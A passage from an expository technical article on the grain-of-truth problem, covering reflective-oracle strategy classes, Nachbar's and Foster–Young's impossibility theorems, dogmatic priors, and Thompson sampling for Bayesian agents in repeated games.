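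30w + 9(1 − w) > 13w + 10(1 − w),

which is true when w is above 1/18. Cooperating risks a loss of 1 for a possible gain of 17.

A player above the threshold can play grim trigger, and one below it should always defect. In both cases the best response is one of the two strategies the players started with. If both players are above the threshold, they cooperate forever. If only one is, it cooperates in the first round and gets 0 while the other gets 4. Each player learns the other's strategy from that round, which isn't equilibrium play, and from then on both defect.

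The example also works with infinitely many strategies. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that cooperate for t rounds, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If t is 0, the strategy always defects, and if t is infinite, it is grim trigger. After either player defects, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect. So the class contains a best response whatever weights a player starts with. A player who is sure its opponent will cooperate for ten rounds, for example, should cooperate for nine. Play between two such players ends in permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

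### Adding tit-for-tat

Leike and colleagues note that if tit-for-tat is added to this class, the best response may lie outside the class. Suppose a player gives tit-for-tat a weight of 0.2 and constant defection a weight of 0.8. The player's three main plans have the following values.

| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, and continue only if the opponent also cooperated | 30 | 9 | 13.2 |
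| Defect first, then cooperate from round 2 if the opponent cooperated in round 1 | 28.3 | 10 | 13.66 |
| Always defect | 13 | 10 | 10.6 |

Defecting in the first round is a safe way to test whether the opponent is a constant defector or tit-for-tat. If the opponent defects, it is the constant defector, and the player loses nothing by testing. If it cooperates, it is tit-for-tat, and the player gets 4. Tit-for-tat then defects in the second round, while the player cooperates and accepts a payoff of 0 to restore cooperation from the third round on. The same test would be disastrous against grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection.

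The second plan is best for any weight on tit-for-tat above 0 and below 10/27 (about 0.37). It isn't in the class, because the original strategies never return to cooperation after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

We could add the second plan to the class, but other best responses would still be missing. Suppose the player gives tit-for-tat the same weight of 0.2, and otherwise expects the opponent to cooperate for five rounds and then defect forever. The player learns nothing about its opponent by cooperating for the first five rounds, so in round 6 it faces the same choice as before. Its best response is to cooperate five times, defect once and return to cooperation if the opponent cooperated in round 6. Each possible delay has a different best response of this kind. A post by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) describes the general pattern. An agent lists the policies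 that it and its opponent might use, but the opponent's best policy is usually not on the list, and adding it makes some other unlisted policy the best one.

### Why larger classes fail

One way to avoid adding strategies one at a time is to start with all computable strategies, meaning those whose probabilities a program can estimate. There are countably many programs, so a prior can give each of these strategies positive weight. But the best response to such a prior need not be computable, as repeated Matching Pennies shows.

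Suppose the matcher has such a prior and some best response to it, b, is computable. We can then write a program c for the mismatcher. In every round, c estimates to within 0.01 the probability that b plays heads given the history so far, then plays the opposite of whichever side seems more likely. So b wins any round against c with probability at most 0.51. If each win is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, b's total value against c is at most 5.1.

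But c is also computable, so it has positive weight in the matcher's prior. Over time, the matcher's predictions merge with the true probabilities. It comes to expect at most about 5.1 from continuing with b, while c, which never randomizes, becomes almost perfectly predictable. If the matcher instead always plays the side it thinks more likely, it can be nearly certain of winning the current round and expect to win at least half of later rounds, for a total of about 5.5. So b is not a best response, and the prior has no computable best response. For more patient players, the same argument works if c makes finer estimates.

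The class of all strategies, computable or not, contains every best response, but it can be too large for a player's beliefs to give every strategy positive weight. At most ten strategies can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have any positive weight. Any infinite game where players have a real choice has uncountably many strategies. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that it is usually impossible to define a useful prior over all of them.

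Any belief about an opponent with two actions also gives zero weight to some strategy, such as always taking whichever action the belief assigns lower probability. The same argument showed why Solomonoff's prior isn't computable, but here the opponent doesn't have to be a program, so the argument applies to every belief. A uniform prior over all infinite sequences of actions doesn't help either. It amounts to expecting fair coin flips, so no history changes its predictions.

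At the other extreme, a single Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially. Each player assumes that every opponent will play the strategy the equilibrium prescribes. These beliefs are correct, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to them. Wyeth and colleagues mention this solution but set it aside because it doesn't necessarily model learning. It also doesn't explain how the players came to expect the same equilibrium, which Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was supposed to do.

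### The weak and strong forms of the property

A player who is unsure about an opponent can treat its belief as one randomized strategy. For example, if it gives tit-for-tat a weight of 0.2 and constant defection 0.8, the equivalent strategy cooperates in the first round with probability 0.2, then continues with tit-for-tat if it cooperated and always defects if it didn't. Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem. The combined strategy gives every history at least a fifth of the probability that tit-for-tat gives it. Similarly, for each member of a class of strategies, a mixture strategy gives every history at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives it. If the class has a mixture strategy, a player can use it as a belief about each opponent separately.

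Wyeth and colleagues state the problem for a class of strategies P and a class of games G. Take any game in G, single out player i, and give every other player any strategy in P. The game and the other players together make up player i's subjective environment, σᵢ. Player i's belief, ξᵢ, gives probabilities for what it will observe after each of its possible actions. The pair (P, G) has the grain of truth property if, for every such choice of game, player and opponents' strategies:

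- σᵢ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξᵢ;
- some best response to ξᵢ is in P.

This is the weak form. In the strong form, ξᵢ must also be a weighted average over a countable list of environments that includes σᵢ with a positive weight. If that weight is w, no event is more than 1/w times as likely in reality as under the player's beliefs. A bound of this kind limited the number of bad forecasts to 345. The weak form ensures only that the ratio stays finite, but sets no limit in advance.

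Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only the weak form, where G contains a single known game. Players who must also learn the game need the strong form, with a best response based on Thompson sampling.

Both forms cover every combination of opponents from P, including opponents who are not choosing best responses to anything. A player can therefore learn to predict opponents from P who are colluding, cooperative or incompetent.

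Whether a class has the property can depend on the players' priors. If a class contains only tit-for-tat and constant defection, and every player gives tit-for-tat a weight above 10/27, then tit-for-tat is a best response and the class has the property in its strong form. If the weight is positive but below 10/27, every best response starts with the test defection and lies outside the class. The grim-trigger class, by contrast, contains a best response to every prior over its members. Several impossibility theorems limit how far such examples can be extended, but Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that includes every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable prior over the class.

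## A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Solving the grain of truth problem requires a class of strategies small enough for a prior to cover every member and large enough to contain the best responses to that prior. The class of all computable strategies is too small, and the class of all strategies is too large. Wyeth and colleagues use a class in between, which consists of every strategy a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle O. They have to show that a program can list this class, that a player can estimate what it faces, that some best response belongs to the class, and that one member of the class can serve as a belief about all the others.

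### Listing every strategy

A strategy belongs to the class if some machine with access to O reads the history and outputs each action with the probability that the strategy gives it. For any reflective oracle O, the class includes every computable strategy. The class is countable because there are countably many machines.

The class of ordinary computable strategies is countable, but no program can list exactly its members, because any program that lists them all must also list machines that sometimes fail to act. Suppose there were such a program, and that there are two actions. Another program could then look up the t-th strategy in round t, estimate how likely it is to take each action, and take the one that seems less likely. This second program would be a computable strategy that differs from every strategy on the list in at least one round.

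With the oracle, we can list every strategy in the class without first working out which machines always act. We list the texts of all oracle machines, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let πₖ be the completion of Tₖ. Every πₖ is a proper strategy in the class, and every strategy in the class appears in the list because completion doesn't change a machine that always acts.

The diagonal argument does not produce a strategy outside this list. Let G be the machine that, in round t, queries the oracle about whether Tₜ takes action 1 with probability above ½, then takes action 0 if the answer is 1 and action 1 if the answer is 0. G is on the list at some position g, so in round g its query is about itself and, like the liar, it takes each action half the time. This creates no contradiction, because G and the machine at position g have the same action probabilities. G also violates a condition in one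 of the impossibility theorems discussed below.

### What one player faces

To find a best response, a player needs to know how likely each percept is after each of its own actions. In a repeated game where everyone sees all the actions, these probabilities come directly from the opponents' strategies. In other games, the opponents know things the player doesn't, and the player has to average over what they might know.

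Suppose an opponent secretly draws a card, which is equally likely to be red or blue. In every round it plays heads with probability 0.9 if the card is red and 0.3 if it is blue. After the player has seen heads once, the probability of seeing heads again is

(½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.3²) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

The numerator is the probability of what the player has seen together with the next percept, summed over everything that might be hidden. The denominator is the same sum without the next percept. Subjective environments in general have this form. The player's own strategy would appear as the same factor in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, and the environment doesn't depend on how the player chooses its actions.

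A machine with access to O can estimate the opponents' probabilities by binary search. It can also estimate the game's probabilities if the game is a program that always returns a percept. The sums have finitely many terms, so the machine can estimate their quotient after any history with positive probability.

### A best response inside the class

Let V(a) be the expected total of discounted rewards if the player takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards, divided by the largest possible total. A machine can estimate V(a) by planning a fixed number of rounds ahead, averaging over percepts and taking the best action at each step. The rounds beyond its plan make little difference. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards after the first 100 rounds are together worth less than 0.0003, out of a possible 10.

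The player may never be able to tell from estimates alone whether two actions are exactly tied, so it leaves the comparison to the oracle. The player makes the same query as the agent described earlier, with V(1) and V(0) in place of the expected utilities. Ties in later rounds don't interfere with planning, because the maximum of two equal values is the same whichever action the player would take.

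This gives every player a best response inside the class. Leike and colleagues note that every environment also has a deterministic best response, but that these are typically not computable with the oracle. A machine computing one would have to break ties in a fixed way, and it cannot detect when there is a tie.

When players know one another's strategies, the construction already produces a Nash equilibrium in games with many moves. Each player's machine obtains the text of all the players' machines by Kleene's theorem, works out the environment they create, and plays a best response to it. Each machine only searches for the others' probabilities and doesn't run the other machines. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain optimal even after histories that never occur in play.

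### A mixture built by a program that refers to itself

Players who don't know one another's strategies need a mixture strategy for the class that can serve as a belief about each opponent. The obvious candidate is a weighted average, where πₖ has weight wₖ. If the weights are 2⁻ᵏ, which sum to 1, the average is easy to sample. A machine picks k at random with these probabilities and lets πₖ choose an action at each step of the history. If any action differs from the history, the machine starts again with a new k. Otherwise, it outputs πₖ's next action. This method is called rejection sampling, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used it with reflective oracles in 2015.

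Simplicity priors are harder to handle, because programs can only approximate their weights from below and the weights sum to less than 1. For a history h, let πₖ(h) be the probability that πₖ takes the actions in h, given the percepts in h. Let S(h) be the sum of wₖπₖ(h) over all k. The prediction for the next action a would be S(ha)/S(h). As with Solomonoff's prediction, estimates of this fraction can rise or fall. There may be no machine that outputs actions with these probabilities, in which case the oracle has nothing to complete.

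Wyeth and colleagues solve this by changing the denominator. They define a program Q, whose completion we can call ζ. Given a history h, Q does the following:

- it obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem;
- it approximates S(ha) from below for each action a;
- it estimates ζ(h), the probability that its own completion gives to the actions so far;
- it outputs action a with probability S(ha)/ζ(h).

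Q can estimate ζ(h) to any accuracy, so it can now produce rising estimates of the whole fraction, which are enough to sample an action. Q draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns more of that interval to each action as the action's estimate rises. Once the number falls in an assigned part, Q outputs the action for that part. If the number falls in a part that Q never assigns, Q runs forever, and the oracle's completion supplies the missing probability.

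ζ is in the class because it is the completion of a machine. To check that it is a mixture strategy, write ζ(a|h) for the probability it gives to action a after h. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so

ζ(ha) = ζ(h) × ζ(a|h) ≥ ζ(h) × S(ha)/ζ(h) = S(ha) ≥ wₖπₖ(ha).

The ζ(h) terms cancel, so it doesn't matter how the oracle divided the missing probability in earlier rounds. Q never has to output actions with a total probability above 1, because the values S(ha) for the different actions add up to S(h), which is at most ζ(h).

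For a small example, suppose that only two strategies have any weight. "Always cooperate" has weight 0.5 and "always defect" has 0.25.

| Round | Probabilities of Q's output | One possible completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate 0.5, defect 0.25, no output 0.25 | Cooperate 0.6, defect 0.4 |
| 2, after cooperation | Cooperate 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, defect 0, no output 0.17 | Cooperate 0.9, defect 0.1 |

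ζ gives two rounds of cooperation a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is above the weight of 0.5 on "always cooperate". A true Bayesian average would be certain of cooperation in round 2, since only one of the two strategies cooperates at all. ζ is a little less sure, but its forecasts still converge, because they depend only on its giving each strategy a fixed fraction of that strategy's own probability.

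Q is one of the machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, so one term in the sum S(ha) is Q's own completed probability of taking action a in the current round. Q finds this probability as it would for any other machine, by giving the machine's text to the oracle and doing a binary search, and it never simulates itself. Simulation would never finish, because Q would have to run a copy of itself on the same history, that copy would have to run another, and so on. Running copies of Q would also not reveal ζ(h), because a run that never ends gives no information about how the oracle divides the missing probability.

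### An opponent that does the opposite

The previous section showed that no computable strategy is a best response to a prior over all computable strategies in repeated Matching Pennies, because some program can predict the matcher and play the opposite. The oracle-computable class contains a similar opponent, so we should explain why the same contradiction doesn't arise.

Suppose the matcher cares only about the current round and believes its opponent plays ζ. Let b be the matcher's best response from the construction above. In each round, the mismatcher asks the oracle whether b will play heads with probability above ½. It plays tails if the answer is 1 and heads if the answer is 0. This mismatcher is in the class, so the matcher's forecasts approach the mismatcher's real probabilities.

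Take a round late enough for the forecast to be within 0.1 of the truth. Let q be the probability that b plays heads.

- If q is above ½, the mismatcher is certain to play tails. The matcher forecasts heads with probability at most 0.1, so it plays tails and q is 0, a contradiction.
- If q is below ½, the mismatcher is certain to play heads. The matcher forecasts heads with probability at least 0.9, so it plays heads and q is 1, another contradiction.

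So q is exactly ½. The matcher randomizes only when its two actions have equal value, so its forecast for the mismatcher must also be ½. That forecast averages the actual mismatcher with every other strategy the matcher hasn't ruled out, so the oracle's answers about b must be random in the proportion that brings the average to ½. The earlier argument relied on an opponent that never randomizes, but this one must, because its only source of information about b gives random answers when q is ½.

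### Convergence in known repeated games

In any repeated game with computable payoffs where everyone sees all the actions, suppose each player knows its own payoffs and believes that every opponent independently plays ζ. A machine with the oracle can estimate the environment that these beliefs describe, so each player has a best response in the class. ζ gives the actions that these best responses produce at least a fixed positive fraction of their real probability, so no player rules out what the others will do. This meets the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, from which Wyeth and colleagues conclude that, for any ε above zero, the players almost surely come to behave almost exactly as in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

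The argument still holds if the players have different priors and each builds its mixture from its own weights. They can also start far from equilibrium. For example, a player who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock in rock-paper-scissors can respond with paper, even though the game's equilibrium is to choose each action a third of the time.

Under a simplicity prior, an opponent's strategy with a program of about 100 bits has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound in the previous section then implies that, in a game with two actions, a player makes on average at most about 3,500 forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the program. These forecasts can happen at any time, so the players cannot tell whether they have reached the stage at which the theorem applies.

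In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. They randomize because the oracle decides between equally good actions, and the players' forecasts eventually keep heads and tails equally good. They aren't instructed to randomize, and a Bayesian player never expects to gain by it. The theorem requires every player to use the same oracle, an assumption that a later section examines.

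Leike and colleagues had already claimed convergence for Bayesian players in 2016, in one sentence, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, write that the earlier paper doesn't prove the claim or explicitly construct the class of strategies. The 2016 paper instead constructs a class of environments and a mixture over them. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires independent beliefs about each opponent, and a mixture over whole environments can't always be separated into such beliefs. Leike and colleagues also say that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which the theorem doesn't require.

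Its conclusion that each player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response is also too strong, because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that play resembles an equilibrium. The two permanent defectors in the previous section meet the theorem's conditions, but one of them never plays an ε-best response. The 2016 paper's main result, about players who don't know the game, uses Thompson sampling and doesn't depend on this claim.

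### Nachbar's theorem

Before reflective oracles, several theorems seemed to rule out a class like this. Kalai and Lehrer's work had raised the hope that Nash equilibrium was the necessary long-run result of players doing what they think best, which would follow if players with cautious beliefs always learned to predict one another. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found an obstacle to this argument, and Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to players who both randomize and only approximately optimize.

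Suppose, for example, that each player is sure the other plays heads with some fixed probability in every round, but doesn't know the probability. If they were right, each would learn the other's probability. But a player with these beliefs chooses heads or tails according to what it has seen so far, so each follows a more sophisticated strategy than the other believes possible.

The theorem considers the strategies that each player thinks the other might use. In the form that Wyeth and colleagues give, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions in the games the theorem covers:

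- Learnability: players learn to predict each other when both use strategies from the class.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple variants of it, such as one that swaps heads and tails.
- Purity: for every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized one gives a probability above some fixed positive number ξ.
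- Consistency: each player has a best response in the class, or one within any ε of the best.

The theorem covers games, for players of any patience, where the most a player can guarantee itself by committing to a single action is less than the most it can guarantee itself by replying to its opponent's mixture, whatever that mixture is. In Matching Pennies, these amounts are 0 and ½. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, both amounts are 1 because defecting is always best, so the theorem doesn't rule out the grim-trigger class, which contains its own best responses.

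The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. The evil twin of a deterministic strategy d for the matcher is the mismatcher's strategy that always plays the opposite of d. If the matcher plays d and learns to predict the twin, it will see that it will lose every round, although it could expect to win at least half of them by playing differently. So d cannot be a best response to any belief that allows the matcher to learn the twin. In a game where both players win if they choose different sides, the evil twin of d is a copy of d.

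Caution and symmetry imply that the class contains the evil twin, and learnability implies that the matcher learns to predict it. This rules out every deterministic best response. Purity extends the argument to randomized best responses. If a randomized strategy is a best response, every action it might take is a best action, so a deterministic strategy that always takes one of those actions is also a best response. That strategy has an evil twin, which leads to the same contradiction.

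The argument also works when the players optimize only approximately. If the randomized strategy is within ε of the best, the deterministic one is within ε/((1 − δ)ξ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the deterministic strategy loses at most 100ε, which can be made as small as we like by making ε small enough.

### Why the oracle's class escapes

Leike replied to this theorem in 2016 that the oracle-computable class violates purity, and Wyeth and colleagues give the same reply. The class is still learnable, because it has a mixture strategy. It also contains best responses and all the simple variants, since a machine can always relabel its output.

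The strategy G violates it. In round t, G does the opposite of what the oracle reports about Tₜ. For every deterministic strategy d in the class, some machine Tₖ on the list carries out d. In round k, the oracle reports d's action with certainty, so G is certain to take the other action. Every such d therefore takes at least one action to which G gives probability zero.

Nachbar also considers a weaker condition, meant for players who sometimes take an action by accident, in which the companion strategy only has to be nearly deterministic. G violates this condition too. If a strategy takes some action with probability 0.99 in round k, where k is its position on the list, the oracle's report is still certain and G still takes the other action.

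Ordinary coin flips would not be enough to violate purity. If a program can estimate the probabilities of a randomized strategy with two actions to within 0.1, a deterministic program can always take the action with the higher estimate, which has a probability of at least 0.4 under the original strategy. This is why Nachbar's results apply to Turing machines with access to coins. When the machines use a reflective oracle, the estimates may be random, so the choice based on them may be random too.

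G violates the theorem's purity condition, but no player has any reason to play G. The best responses matter more, and they must violate it too. The class meets all the other conditions, so if a best response to ζ had a deterministic companion in the class, Nachbar's proof would lead to a contradiction. In the games the theorem covers, every deterministic strategy in the class must therefore, after some history, take an action that the best response would never take there, so no machine that uses the oracle can remove the randomness at ties.

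Nachbar argues that a prudent player's beliefs should satisfy purity, meaning that if the player thinks its opponent might use some randomized strategy, it should also allow for at least one simple version of that strategy that doesn't randomize. In the oracle's class, that version may be impossible to carry out. If so, and if every opponent relies on the same oracle, a player who leaves it out isn't overlooking anything an opponent could do.

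Nachbar also argues that if players can learn to predict each other and their best responses are among the strategies they anticipate, then their beliefs must already include something like an equilibrium assumption, though it need not be as strong as expecting one particular equilibrium. This does seem to apply to the players with the oracle. They allow for every strategy in a very large class, but the class depends on O, which is a fixed point that already gives consistent answers about all those strategies, so the equilibrium assumption is in the oracle rather than in the players' beliefs about each other.

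In the published version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), Nachbar concludes that if players anticipate a rich enough set of strategies and learn to predict them, neither anticipates any of the other's best responses. Norman (2022) avoids this by showing that convergence to Nash equilibrium requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. This weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, and Norman gives two examples where players do learn. He needs no oracle, but his result applies to fewer games than that of Wyeth and colleagues.

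### Payoffs with a random component

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility theorem in *Impossibility of predicting*. It puts no restrictions on the players' priors, their learning rules or how much they care about the future. Foster and Young add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs before the game starts. For almost every draw, the players neither learn to predict each other nor come close to a Nash equilibrium.

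Matching Pennies again shows how this works. Suppose the matcher gets 1 + x for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, where x is a random real number between −0.1 and 0.1 that only the matcher knows. If it cares only about the current round and forecasts heads with probability f, it is indifferent when

(1 + x)f = 1 − f, or x = (1 − 2f)/f.

Each history leads to one forecast, so at most one value of x produces a tie after that history. There are only countably many histories, and a random real number has zero chance of equaling one of countably many values. So the matcher almost surely never faces a tie and never randomizes. The same is true of the mismatcher if its payoffs also have a random component. If both learned to predict each other, each would become nearly certain of the other's next action and make the winning reply, which is impossible because only one of them can win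 each round.

Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. One is that their class is countable, so it can't cover arbitrary real payoffs. A player has to calculate with x to compare its actions, and a machine with the oracle can estimate only countably many real numbers. A random x is almost surely not one of them, so the player's best response is outside the class and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

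This shows that the two theorems are consistent, but only by excluding nearly all of the games that Foster and Young consider. The post *fixed points in mortal population games* cites their theorem and Nachbar's as evidence that the grain of truth requirement is very strict. It instead proposes infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's models can be partial and need not give an exact probability to everything.

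The exclusion looks less serious if payoffs have finite precision. Suppose chance draws x with ten decimal digits instead of infinitely many. Every possible version of the matcher then has a best response in the class, and ζ gives each of these responses positive weight, so the convergence theorem applies whichever x is drawn. Foster and Young's argument fails because each x now has a positive probability, so the actual x can be one of the values that produce a tie. To make the matcher indifferent, the mismatcher has to play heads with probability 1/2.1 (about 0.476) if x is 0.1, and ½ if x is 0. These two cases tend to produce different histories, and the forecast can be exactly 1/2.1 after one kind and exactly ½ after the other.

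More precise payoffs make learning slower. If each extra digit in an opponent's payoffs divides the weight of its strategy by ten, each digit adds about 115 to the bound on the average number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. This bound is finite for any finite number of digits but grows without limit as digits are added, so it gives no guarantee for the real-valued payoffs in Foster and Young's theorem.

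Players can sometimes learn even when there are uncountably many possibilities. Nachbar points out that they can learn an opponent's fixed probability of playing heads, which may be any real number from 0 to 1, because opponents with nearly the same probability behave in nearly the same way. But players with nearly the same payoffs may behave very differently, because near a tie, a tiny change in payoffs can switch a player's best response from always playing heads to always playing tails.

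Wyeth and colleagues also reply that Foster and Young's argument cannot work with a reflective oracle. The mixture includes machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle's answers determine how they are completed. They argue that this gives the oracle enough influence over the forecasts to make two actions exactly equal in value. The same effect occurs without such machines in the game against the opponent that does the opposite, where the oracle's random answers about the matcher brought the matcher's forecast to exactly ½.

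This reply removes the difficulty for payoffs that the oracle's machines can compute. The exact tie follows from the requirement that the oracle be right about every machine at once. But the players' priors come from an oracle that already accounts for how every possible player responds to those priors, so the players haven't learned to reach the tie from arbitrary beliefs. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for players whose beliefs don't come from such an oracle.

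Whether the players can compute with a typical real-valued payoff x depends on whether we choose the oracle or x first. If we choose the oracle first, almost every x is uncomputable with it. If we choose x first, we can find a reflective oracle whose answers encode x, since every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. The players can then compute their best responses, and the convergence argument applies again. But the oracle everyone uses now contains information about a payoff that only the matcher was supposed to know. Such an oracle is also almost surely not limit-computable, because only countably many real numbers are limit-computable.

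Game theorists can also change what players have to predict. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how players who never randomize can appear to do so, because their actions depend on small payoff differences that the others can't see. Nachbar notes that when payoffs are private, requiring players to predict an opponent's actual strategy can be too demanding. They may only need to predict the opponent's general rule, which gives a strategy for each set of payoffs it might have. A matcher who forecasts heads with probability ½ can then be right about the rule, even if the mismatcher's payoffs have already determined that it will play tails. Foster and Young themselves later gave up the Bayesian assumption and studied players who sometimes throw out their beliefs and start again.

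## Learning when the game itself is unknown

The Bayesian players in the previous section know the rules and their own payoffs and see every action, but they don't know one another's strategies. A player without this knowledge sees only its own actions and the percepts that follow them, so it has to learn the game and the other players at the same time. The game and the other players together form an environment that a machine with the shared oracle can produce. If the player's prior gives positive weight to every such environment, it includes the real one. The player then has a grain of truth and learns to predict what it sees. It may still act badly forever, because it learns only about the actions it takes.

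### An action that might be a trap

Suppose an agent can press a button, which gives a reward of 0.5, or pull a lever. The lever either gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on or is a trap that breaks the machine, so that every later reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth 5. Pulling the lever is worth 10 if it is good and 0 if it is a trap.

An agent that gives the trap a probability of 0.6 expects a reward of only 4 from the lever, so it presses the button. The button gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing about the lever and faces the same choice next round. If the lever is good, the agent forever gets half the reward it could.

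Given its beliefs, the agent is right to leave the lever alone. Leike points out that Bayesian agents explore when they expect it to increase their reward, and this one would pull the lever at once if it gave the trap a probability of 0.4. But some priors make exploration look too dangerous. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI doesn't come to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that researchers had conjectured it almost surely would.

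Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far a prior can distort an agent's behavior. They take any computable strategy π and any mixture ξ over all the environments, and build what they call a dogmatic prior:

- Let ν be an environment that behaves as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates.
- Combine ν and ξ, giving ξ a weight ε times as large as the weight of ν.

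While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. We scale values so that the largest possible total reward is 1. Deviating is then worth nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so on average it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, this bound is about 0.09, so the agent sticks to π whenever ξ predicts that π will earn more than 0.1.

Such an agent can keep playing one slot machine for its whole life because that machine pays something. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent does worse than random guessing. The threat of later punishment does not deter an agent that cares only about the current reward.

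The dogmatic prior still gives every environment a positive weight. It can also be close to an ordinary simplicity prior, as measured by how many extra bits one universal machine needs to run another's programs. For ε = 0.1, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs is roughly the length of a description of the ordinary machine, π and ε.

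In their solution to the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues give two players dogmatic priors in repeated Matching Pennies. Neither player knows the game or that it has an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third, which is enough to keep both from experimenting. Each learns to predict its rewards, although either could win every round by changing its strategy.

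In a known repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that such play would resemble a Nash equilibrium in which the opponents punish deviations as the player expects. Here the matcher expects to get nothing after deviating, but no opponent could cause that, because the matcher can win half the rounds on average by flipping a coin. Its false belief is about the game itself, so changing the opponent's strategy cannot make it true.

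### A standard for learning to act well

To say what a better learner should achieve, we compare it with an agent that knows the true environment. After a history h, let V\*(h) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any strategy could still earn, and V(h) the total that the learner's own strategy will earn on average. Both are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class,

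E[V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞.

Here hₜ is the history before round t, and the average is over the histories the learner itself produces. The agent with the button fails this test if the lever is good, because its gap stays at 0.5.

Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, the condition is equivalent to requiring that, for every ε > 0, the probability of a gap larger than ε tends to zero. The learner may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they become rare. For example, a learner that makes a mistake in round t with probability 1/t, independently of other rounds, almost surely makes infinitely many, even though the probability of a mistake in round t tends to zero as t grows.

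The comparison starts from the history the learner has reached, so opportunities it has already destroyed don't count against it. This makes the standard easier to meet than it may appear.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling meets this standard. It dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for what are now called bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extend it to any countable class of environments. Their agent repeats three steps:

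1. Draw one environment at random, using the current posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow an optimal strategy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights on everything observed, make ε smaller, and draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which the remaining rewards make up at most a fraction ε of the total. With a discount factor γ, it is the smallest k for which γᵏ ≤ ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, k is 44, since 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. Reducing ε to 0.001 lengthens the horizon to 66 rounds.

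The agent commits to a hypothesis for this long because some discoveries take several steps. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to a hypothesis in which a treasure lies at the end of a ten-step path, and it would take each of those steps only when acting on that hypothesis. If the agent drew a new hypothesis at every step and its weights didn't change, it would complete the path with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If it commits to its first draw for all ten steps, the probability is 0.1.

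In the lever example, the agent has a 0.4 probability of drawing the hypothesis that the lever is good, in which case it pulls the lever. Otherwise it presses the button for at least 44 rounds, learns nothing about the lever, and draws again with the same probabilities. After ten draws, the chance that it still hasn't pulled the lever is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

By the agent's own initial beliefs, this plan is worse than pressing the button. Its expected value is about 4.6 instead of 5, because the agent usually pulls a lever it thinks is probably a trap.

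Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. When ε is 0.1, about one draw in eleven is an ordinary environment from ξ. Eventually the agent draws one whose best strategy differs from π and follows that strategy. Any reward above 0 after this deviation disproves ν.

### Carrying out the sampling with an oracle

Players can learn about one another only if their hypotheses can include the others' Thompson samplers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a Thompson sampler is oracle-computable if its prior is estimable and the weights sum to 1.

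The possible environments can be listed in the same way as the strategies in the previous section, and the oracle completes the percepts of any machine that may not halt. Each environment has an optimal strategy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. The machine also needs the posterior weights, which it rescales by dividing by a sum over every environment on the list. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the machine can stop when the remaining prior weights are too small to matter. If the prior weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the environments after the first 20 have a total prior weight below one millionth.

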